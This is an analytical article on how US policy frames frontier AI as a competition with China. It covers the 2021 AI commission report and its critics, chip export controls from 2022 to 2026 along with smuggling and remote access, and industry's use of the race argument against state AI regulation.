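# Great power competition as the lens of US policy on frontier AI

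## The strategies of 2017 and 2018 and the AI commission of 2021

Great power competition is long-term rivalry for power and influence among the strongest states. Since 2017 US officials have used the phrase for rivalry with China and Russia, and increasingly with China alone. "Strategic competition", the term the Pentagon chose in 2018 and the Biden administration later preferred, means nearly the same thing. Officials have also come to judge frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, mainly by how a model, chip or regulation affects the country's standing against its rivals.

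The 2017 National Security Strategy and the 2018 National Defense Strategy set this course. A National Security Strategy is the president's public statement of the threats facing the country and how to meet them. Federal law requires the White House to send it to Congress. A National Defense Strategy turns it into military priorities. Congress ordered the defense strategy after growing dissatisfied with the reviews the Pentagon had previously produced every four years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018).

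In the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), the Trump administration broke with two decades of policy. Earlier governments had assumed that trade and membership in international institutions would turn rivals into partners. The administration judged that this premise had for the most part "turned out to be false", and it called China and Russia "revisionist powers", states that want to change the international order. A month later, the Department of Defense applied this view to military priorities in its *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018): "Inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism, is now the primary concern". The Carnegie Endowment's *Making Sense of the U.S. National Defense Strategy* (2018) pointed out that the list of threats had changed little from earlier strategies, but their order of priority had changed dramatically.

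AI took up little room in either strategy. The White House listed it among technologies to prioritize, beside encryption and gene editing, and remarked that the field was "progressing rapidly". The Pentagon promised to "invest broadly" in its military uses. The White House's concept of a "National Security Innovation Base" had wider effects than these passages on AI. It referred to the American network of universities, national laboratories and private companies that turns ideas into products. Once officials treated that network as a security asset, ordinary academic and commercial dealings became a security matter. The White House warned of rivals who gained expertise through "largely legitimate, legal transfers", promised tighter screening of foreign investment, and said it would consider restrictions on foreign science students.

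Meanwhile, in July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, which attached a specific date to American fears.

### The commission and its argument

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018. The charter already framed AI as a competition, directing the commission to consider how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in the field (Klare, 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). The assignment did not cover whether the country should seek such an advantage.

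Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. By November 2019 the commission had settled on seven principles. The first one listed in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* is that global leadership in AI is a national security priority. *The Final Report*, delivered on March 1, 2021, has sixteen chapters in two parts. "Defending America in the AI Era" covers the armed forces, intelligence, weapons, testing and civil liberties, and "Winning the Technology Competition" covers talent, research money, chips, intellectual property and export controls. Most chapters come with a "blueprint" of steps for named agencies, and an appendix contains draft legislation.

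The commission's argument starts from the breadth of AI's uses. Its draft called AI "a very different kind of general-purpose technology", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*. In the final version, NSCAI's *Executive Summary* went further and said AI was "not even comparable" to a general-purpose technology like electricity, because a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person confers an advantage in any field, civilian or military. On this argument, states that adopt such machines widely will gain both economic and military power.

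In the commission's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work argued that rivals, criminals and terrorists would all have AI, because much of it is commercial, often open-source, and spreads quickly. They concluded that the country could not defend itself against AI-enabled threats without "ubiquitous AI capabilities" of its own. They also argued that the government was far from ready and that the country's hardware supply was fragile, since a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips.

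The commissioners presented China as a rival close enough to win. Schmidt and Work called it "an AI peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to surpass the United States within a decade. Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners wrote that China had the might and talent to do so "if current trends do not change". They thus relied on both an ambition and a conditional forecast, which are different kinds of evidence. They also argued on the basis of values that China's use of AI for surveillance and repression showed what its leadership in the field might bring. They concluded that Washington should "embrace the AI competition" and organize the whole government to win it.

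### What the commissioners recommended

Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, called that a "modest down payment", and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. Under the plan, the Pentagon would raise its AI research budget from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, and other agencies would raise theirs to $32 billion by 2026, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). The armed forces and intelligence agencies would be "AI-ready" by 2025. A new White House Technology Competitiveness Council would direct the effort, and a Digital Service Academy would train civilians for it.

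The commissioners set a goal of staying at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chips, a generation being one step in the industry's progress toward smaller and denser circuits. They proposed that the government spend perhaps $35 billion on reviving domestic chip manufacturing and offer a 40% tax credit for investment in it. They also wanted to slow China down. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* proposes that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt "presumptive denial" of export licenses for advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Officials would then refuse a license unless there was a case for an exception.

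The commissioners were also cautious about controls. They warned that over-protection could stifle innovation and damage American competitiveness, and NSCAI's *Technology Protection Blueprint for Action* (2021) called on the president to declare that controls "will not supplant investment and innovation". For AI chips themselves, they recommended only reporting requirements and controls on particular uses, to keep American chips from being used in human rights abuses. The October 2022 chip rule went much further, restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole.

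The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gives their reasons. States had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which no military would allow. Russian and Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrict the states that honored it.

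The same chapter contains the report's most cooperative proposals. The commissioners feared that AI would speed up fighting and leave less time to stop an escalation that nobody intended. They therefore wanted Washington to:

- state publicly that only human beings may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same;
- discuss AI and crisis stability in its existing security dialogue with Russia, and open an equivalent dialogue with China;
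- explore an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, on the model of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement;
- negotiate "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a system from escalating in specified situations until a human intervened;
- pay for research into ways of verifying future arms control.

The commission even considered sharing some safeguards with Russia and China. There was a precedent from the 1970s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent the unauthorized arming of a nuclear weapon.

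### Objections, and the answers in the report

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued that the commissioners relied on six "unexamined premises". She listed them in an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and explained them in an interview with Hendrix (2021), *AI and National Security*. She said the commissioners assumed that security comes from military dominance, which in turn comes from AI; that they were independent; that "AI" names a coherent technology; that they were merely observing an arms race with China; that every weakness in AI calls for more investment; and that autonomous weapons are inevitable.

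Suchman argued that talk of an arms race, which is central to the report, makes investment look necessary, and that the investment then produces the race. She saw the same circularity in the treatment of speed. The commissioners warned that automation would make war too fast for human judgment, yet their remedy included more automation. Their proposed talks, tripwires and incidents agreement partly address her criticism, since they are attempts to slow events down. The commissioners also described mutual suspicion over automated nuclear command as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, but they did not extend that reasoning to the competition as a whole. Part of Suchman's complaint here applies to Congress, which had set the aim of technological advantage in the commission's charter.

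Her view that AI was essentially data analysis, and the term largely a marketing label, is less convincing now that general-purpose models have been built. Her narrower warning about targeting is stronger. She said software can learn to tell cats from dogs because those categories are stable, whereas "combatant" and "non-combatant" depend on context and contested judgments. The commissioners answered that accurate target recognition could reduce misidentification, and that a human commander must remain responsible for weighing civilian harm. They also pointed to a Pentagon directive requiring senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before it enters service. Testing can catch a system that misses its target, but it helps much less when the people who label the data disagree about who counts as a target. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous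 Weapons* made the related criticism that the commissioners recognized such weapons can behave unpredictably but gave too little thought to what this means for civilians and international law.

The commissioners rejected a treaty banning autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify it, yet they recommended a pledge to keep nuclear launch under human control, which they admitted was equally unverifiable, on the ground that it "could still be stabilizing". The most likely explanation is that a ban would have taken something away from the Pentagon, while the pledge matched existing American policy.

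Michael Klare, a writer on arms control, described the draft as having "a distinct Cold War character", with AI in place of the missile. He was harsher about the final version in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, predicting that leading universities would become outposts of the Pentagon and that scholars with the slightest tie to China would lose their posts. This overstates what the commissioners proposed. They asked for stricter vetting of visa applicants linked to foreign militaries, but they also wrote that the country did not need to cut most research ties with China, and that 85% to 90% of Chinese doctoral-level talent stayed in the United States after graduating. It is harder to dismiss Klare's more modest claim that any such vetting would be difficult to run without discriminating against Chinese scholars.

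Klare gave the commissioners credit for their treatment of escalation. In November 2020 a group of arms control experts had urged them to insist on tripwires, talks with both Russia and China, and human control of nuclear decisions. Klare wrote that all of these entered the report "in one form or another". AI safety groups had less success in broadening the commission's scope. The Future of Life Institute (2020) and its partners asked the commissioners to bring pandemics and other non-traditional threats into their main work. Schmidt and Work did write that countries should "race together" on goals such as vaccines, but they moved directly from there to the need to beat China.

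The commission gave civil liberties a chapter of their own, but the chapter's summary begins with the spread of "techno-authoritarian governance" abroad and presents American protections as a model to set against it. This makes privacy part of the rivalry, and it is unclear how privacy would fare if protecting it slowed the United States down.

The report is least helpful on concerns about industry's role in writing it. Suchman observed that the commission's members included current and former executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, along with leaders of universities partly funded by Pentagon grants, all with an interest in more spending on AI. Schmidt and Work stressed that the commission was bipartisan, but that does not address this interest. The interest does not make the recommendations wrong, and the commission needed technical expertise. It does suggest that the calls for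 research money and partnership with American companies deserve the most suspicion. The export controls deserve less, since they would reduce American equipment makers' sales in China.

The commission closed in October 2021. That same month, Schmidt and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, started the Special Competitive Studies Project, a standing, privately funded advocacy body with the same stated goals. The AI Now Institute argued that this helped to turn the race with China from an occasional talking point into an institution, and technology companies into "strategic national assets".

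### What can be traced to the report

Some of the commission's influence came before the final report. The members sent Congress recommendations throughout 2020, including one for a Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology. Congress authorized a committee of that name in the defense act for fiscal 2021, which took effect two months before the report appeared. The commission's influence is fairly clear here because the statute matches the proposal.

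The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, is a weaker example of the commission's influence, although it looks like its greatest success. The law provided $39 billion in grants, $13 billion for research and a 25% tax credit, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024). Schmidt and Work had asked for roughly that much in incentives, and for a larger credit. But lawmakers had introduced the *CHIPS for America Act*, with a 40% credit, in 2020, and Congress authorized the grant program before the commission finished its report. The commission's endorsement may have helped to secure the money, but the order of events does not establish that. The funding also proved less durable than the commissioners had hoped. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of $31.5 billion in direct awards and had canceled research awards worth $7.8 billion,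 according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

US policy on chipmaking equipment closely resembles what the commission recommended. In 2021 the commission named the Netherlands and Japan as the countries to win over. Washington imposed its own controls in October 2022 and then pressed both governments to join. The Dutch later introduced licensing for advanced equipment, under rules translated in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. But officials could have reached the same policy without reading the report. Only a few countries make these machines, and China might have recovered from the American controls in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help, as CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains. US officials had also begun lobbying the Dutch over the most advanced machines before the commission reported.

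The commissioners wanted the nuclear pledge in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and the Pentagon's 2022 review did commit to keeping a human "in the loop". This restated existing policy, so here too the commission may have contributed only the suggestion to publish it.

The commission's members and staff provide a more direct link to chip policy. Jason Matheny, one of the 15 commissioners, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 to coordinate technology and national security. Chris McGuire, a former commission staff member, later handled technology policy at the National Security Council. Both brought the commission's reasoning into offices that dealt with chip controls. It is harder to say how much of that reasoning made it into any particular rule, and Matheny had already left for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, when the October 2022 rule came out.

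## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Export controls ban, or require a license for, the sale of listed goods, software or services to listed countries or firms. Chips became their main target in AI because governments can count chips and stop them at a border, while people move between countries and methods spread through published papers. Frontier AI also needs a great deal of compute (the chips and data centers that train and run models), and few firms can make the best chips. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design many of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, in factories that depend on machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Nearly every advanced chip is made with American software or equipment, so the US government claims authority even over chips that never enter the United States.

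### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

On September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, changed the purpose of the controls. Until then, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), officials had blocked exports that had a likely military use or would cost the United States its edge in commercial technology with military applications. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old policy as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

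Only eighteen months earlier, the AI commission had proposed a lead of two generations. A fixed lead lets China improve as long as the United States improves too, but under Sullivan's formula any Chinese progress counts as a loss and officials can never do enough. Sullivan justified his formula by the "foundational nature" of such chips, on which many other technologies depend. He also pointed to that year's sanctions on Russia as evidence that export controls could hurt an adversary as well as prevent harm.

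On September 1 the public learned of new restrictions that kept Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

### The rule of October 7, 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, turned Sullivan's aim into regulation three weeks after the speech. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered AI chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and the help Americans could give to Chinese chip factories.

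A chip needed a license if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The data rate matters because companies train large models on thousands of connected chips. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, met both thresholds, with a score just under 5,000 and a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Separate provisions covered parts for any Chinese supercomputer capable of 100 quadrillion high-precision operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet.

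For chipmaking, the bureau restricted equipment bound for Chinese plants that made:

- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or better;
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how closely its circuits sit, of 18 nanometers or less;
- flash storage with 128 or more layers.

American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a license to support such plants, even if they supplied no American goods. The restrictions on equipment took effect on October 7, those on American personnel on October 12 and those on chips on October 21.

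These controls covered shipments of goods and support for factories but not remote access, so a Chinese company that could not import an A100 could still rent time on one in Singapore.

### The later turns

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, chips for the Chinese market with slower connections that kept them under the second threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). In October 2023 the bureau replaced the connection test with one for processing power per unit of chip area, which covered both chips. It also extended licensing requirements to dozens of countries through which chips might pass, and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the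 processor in an AI chip, and to more types of chipmaking equipment.

The Biden administration's last major step was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on January 15, 2025. It would have sorted countries into tiers, with few limits for close allies, caps for most others and a near-total ban for China. It also controlled the weights (trained numerical parameters) of some advanced closed models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it for another eighteen months.

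The US reversed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with the 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the administration began requiring a license for it, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold stock. In July officials said they would approve licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing score.

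The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on January 15, 2026. For chips with a processing score under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold. Exporters had to show that American customers would face no delays, submit to independent testing, and limit shipments to China and Macau to half of what they shipped to American customers. The bureau still presumed denial for a Chinese company's data center in a country such as Malaysia, though the company could lawfully rent chips there from someone else.

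The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close that gap on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it will provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant compute at a combined processing score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s, across one data center or several linked ones. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

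The bureau also began to require licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies that meet reporting conditions. It made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Chinese companies may still build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags*.

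The November rule almost never mentions "AI". Under an executive order issued that September, federal agencies write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead. Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far more capable than any person, but in these texts an "advanced SI chip" is what officials called an advanced AI chip a few months earlier.

### Denying compute or selling dependence

In the January rule, officials justified H200 sales by the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". Ten months later, they restricted chip rentals on national security grounds. The goal of beating China could justify both measures, because it leaves open whether the United States gains more by letting China use American chips or by denying it access.

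Supporters of denying chips to China point to its shortage of compute. They argue that if Chinese companies cannot get enough good chips, they will train fewer and weaker models, and the People's Liberation Army will have less to work with. They consider this urgent because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Automated researchers run on chips, so a country with more chips could run more of them and lengthen its lead. Croucher (2026) makes this argument in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their pre-October 2025 rate. The size of the eventual advantage is still in dispute, since humans supply most of the judgment in AI research.

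Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants China to depend on American chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He accepted that American buyers should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than anyone else. Opponents of tighter controls argue that they push China to build its own industry, while sales fund American research and keep Chinese developers on American software. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, likewise argued in 2025 that banning the H20, a weaker chip, would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

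The argument for selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology needs careful checking because Nvidia profits from the policy, but that is no reason to dismiss it. The argument's weak point is that China must be willing to stay dependent. Beijing made technological self-reliance a national priority in its 2016 five-year plan, well before the chip controls, and has discouraged companies from buying American chips that Washington was ready to sell. A government that sees dependence as a danger will probably use imported chips to fill a gap while it builds replacements. Denying China the chips has a similar weakness, because it forces Chinese buyers to turn to domestic suppliers, which improve as they fill more orders.

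Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports denying China AI chips on safety grounds. In September 2026 he urged the industry to slow its gains in capability so that safety work could catch up. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, explains the link to chips. If self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify limits on the pace of development, the United States can accept them only if China slows down as well. Export controls would then give safety researchers more time by slowing China.

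The argument answers a real objection to a one-sided pause, that the other side would catch up. But it works only if American companies use their lead to be more cautious, and no chip rule requires that. It is also in tension with Sullivan's formula, because a country that wants the largest possible lead has none to give up and will treat each month of advantage as a reason to go faster. Croucher urges the United States both to build faster at home and to use the wider margin for safety. The alternative is a slowdown that both governments agree to. Tighter controls could make Beijing less willing to discuss one, although they also give Washington something to trade.

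### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, under two US policy scenarios. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips but channels the business through large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licenses. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

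| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement produces the larger lead whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly. Huang's side would reply that the columns are not independent, because strict controls make Chinese output grow quickly. If that is entirely right, the fair comparison for 2030 is between strict enforcement with fast growth and a transactional policy with slow growth, and both give a fivefold advantage. On these figures, the self-reliance argument can at most cancel the benefit of strict enforcement by 2030, and strict enforcement would still have produced the larger lead in 2027.

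The ratio of compute does not account for lost revenue, Chinese retaliation or the leverage Huang hopes to gain from dependence. The strict scenario also assumes that enforcement works, and so far it has not. Rhodium Group itself expects an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two scenarios, because fear of retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will probably keep policy from settling.

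### Smuggled and rented chips

According to Croucher, the research nonprofit Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute. The lower bound reflects public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000, though courts have tested few of them.

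*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The discrepancy is consistent with smuggling, but it does not show what the shipments contained.

Nanos and colleagues found a larger mismatch with Taiwan. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Most of the gap may arise because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in only one set of figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are better evidence, because shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much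 for ordinary servers.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace chips through university purchases and regional shipping routes. Such work can establish that a route exists but is less useful for estimating how many chips pass through it.

Renting remote access to chips adds to China's AI compute without breaking any law that applied before November 2026. Smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of that compute, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026). The release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, drew attention to the rental business, and US officials began mapping it in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc 2026).

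Despite leaks in the controls, only roughly 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China since 2022, compared with about 72% in the United States, according to Epoch's tracker. The controls do not account for all of that difference. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Chinese laboratories are short of capital as well as chips, and American companies would have outspent them even without the controls.

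The case of Megaspeed, a data center operator in Singapore, showed how uncertain enforcement had been. Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. US investigators looked into whether it had sent chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce Department about the inquiry. According to reports summarized by Rhodium Group, the department then paused its investigation and delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Commerce blacklisted the company on November 23, 2026, after the case became a public scandal.

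The sequence shows how much depended on the discretion of a single department, though it does not prove that Nvidia's call caused the delay. However, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

At the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. That defense points to a difficulty with the new rule, which also depends on what a seller knows about its customers. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but officials still have to prove it. Senators of both parties wanted tougher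 enforcement. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the door to China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, attacked the administration for letting Nvidia's sales go ahead.

### Chinese chips and open models

The best available comparison for judging self-reliance is between Huawei and Nvidia. Huawei makes fewer chips and each is weaker, so it produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit the main ways it could expand.

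This forecast is based on Huawei's plans and known bottlenecks. It cannot show how Huawei would have fared without the controls. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales give Huawei customers, while restrictions on equipment and memory limit how many chips it can make. Huang's warning about self-reliance therefore applies to the ban on chip sales but is a poor argument for relaxing controls on chipmaking equipment.

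Controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Jin and colleagues counted forks, the copies developers make of a GitHub project to work on it, around major US policy events. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese language-model projects and by 0.012 for American ones, with the widest differences around export controls on compute. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted toward methods that use less computing power.

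The American projects serve as a comparison group, which helps rule out a worldwide surge of interest in AI as the whole explanation, but not causes that affected China more at the same time. ChatGPT, for example, was released less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule and was not officially available in China, which alone gave Chinese developers a reason to turn to models they could run themselves. Beijing had also promoted open-source software before the controls. The study shows an association, which is how it describes its finding.

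Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists engage with Chinese open models at similar rates, and that researchers at American companies use them too, although US patents almost never mention them. A larger American stock of chips does not prevent this use, because a developer in any country can download a finished model without the compute needed to train it.

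## The race with China as an argument against AI regulation

The US government cites the rivalry with China to justify export controls, which restrict American companies. Technology companies and their allies cite the same rivalry to oppose restrictions at home. This is one form of the race argument, the claim that the United States must adopt or avoid a particular AI policy because China would otherwise win.

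### The argument in use

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified at a Senate hearing on privacy after a scandal over the misuse of user data. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that restricting American work on facial recognition would let them pull ahead. A photographer captured his notes, which included a reply in case senators proposed splitting up Facebook. It said that a breakup "strengthens Chinese companies", according to the AI Now Institute. The argument that regulation helps China is therefore older than any serious proposal to regulate frontier AI.

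California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. A campaign website funded by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument worked.

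The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI had already told US intelligence officials that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Both proposals called for more government involvement in AI, which shows that the race argument can support many different policies.

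In a March 13, 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI cited the race with China as a reason to build data centers faster, buy more AI for government and loosen copyright limits on training data. The submission mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which a trade association leader called "important in the race against China". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

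In July 2025 the Trump administration made the argument official policy. Its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, opens by stating that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which it compares to the space race. The plan calls for cutting "red tape" and discouraging state regulation. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's opening section also describes a race with adversaries, and says American companies must be free of burdensome regulation to win it.

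States kept legislating anyway. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that they were passing narrower laws than before, on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and preventing catastrophes. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The dispute continued in late November, when *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the previous December. Leading the Future, a campaign fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

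The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, argues that a "patchwork" of state laws would let China get ahead in AI. Companies may well find fifty sets of rules expensive, but that would be true even if China had no AI industry. Rules on how chatbots talk to children have little effect on how fast a laboratory trains its next model. The rivalry with China adds most to the case against rules on developing frontier models.

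Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the earlier spread of such talk in *Mainframes* (2020). They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for passages that presented AI as a competition, such as an arms race, a "Sputnik moment" or a battle for talent. They then sorted the passages by whether they used the competition frame to explain the world, used it to motivate a change, or criticized it. The number of articles using the frame grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before the National Security Strategy that named China a rival. Most writers used the frame to explain. Americans who used it to motivate change were most often affiliated with the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

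The researchers called these findings provisional, and their definition included rivalry between companies, so the results are of little use for judging how widespread talk of a race with China was. They do suggest that officials adopted a frame already familiar from the press, and that industry was using it to push for change well before there was a frontier AI law to oppose.

### What the argument assumes

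In its strong form the race argument against regulation depends on four claims:

- AI competition has a finish line, and the first to cross it gains a lasting advantage;
- China is running toward it;
- regulation would slow the United States enough to affect the result;
- an American victory would be safer than the alternatives.

### A finish line and a lasting lead

The argument that the AI race has a finish line starts with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this argument the "dominance doctrine". On this view, a country that starts with slightly better systems pulls further ahead, then uses its lead to develop weapons and defenses that rivals cannot match, until it could disable their forces with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI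 researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of a few months might be enough.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version within four months. Competitors also train models on the outputs of better ones. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose.

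Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last. The United States and its allies have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and advanced lithography, where success depends on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Compute is more like these technologies than like published methods, so export controls can preserve an advantage that secrecy about algorithms cannot.

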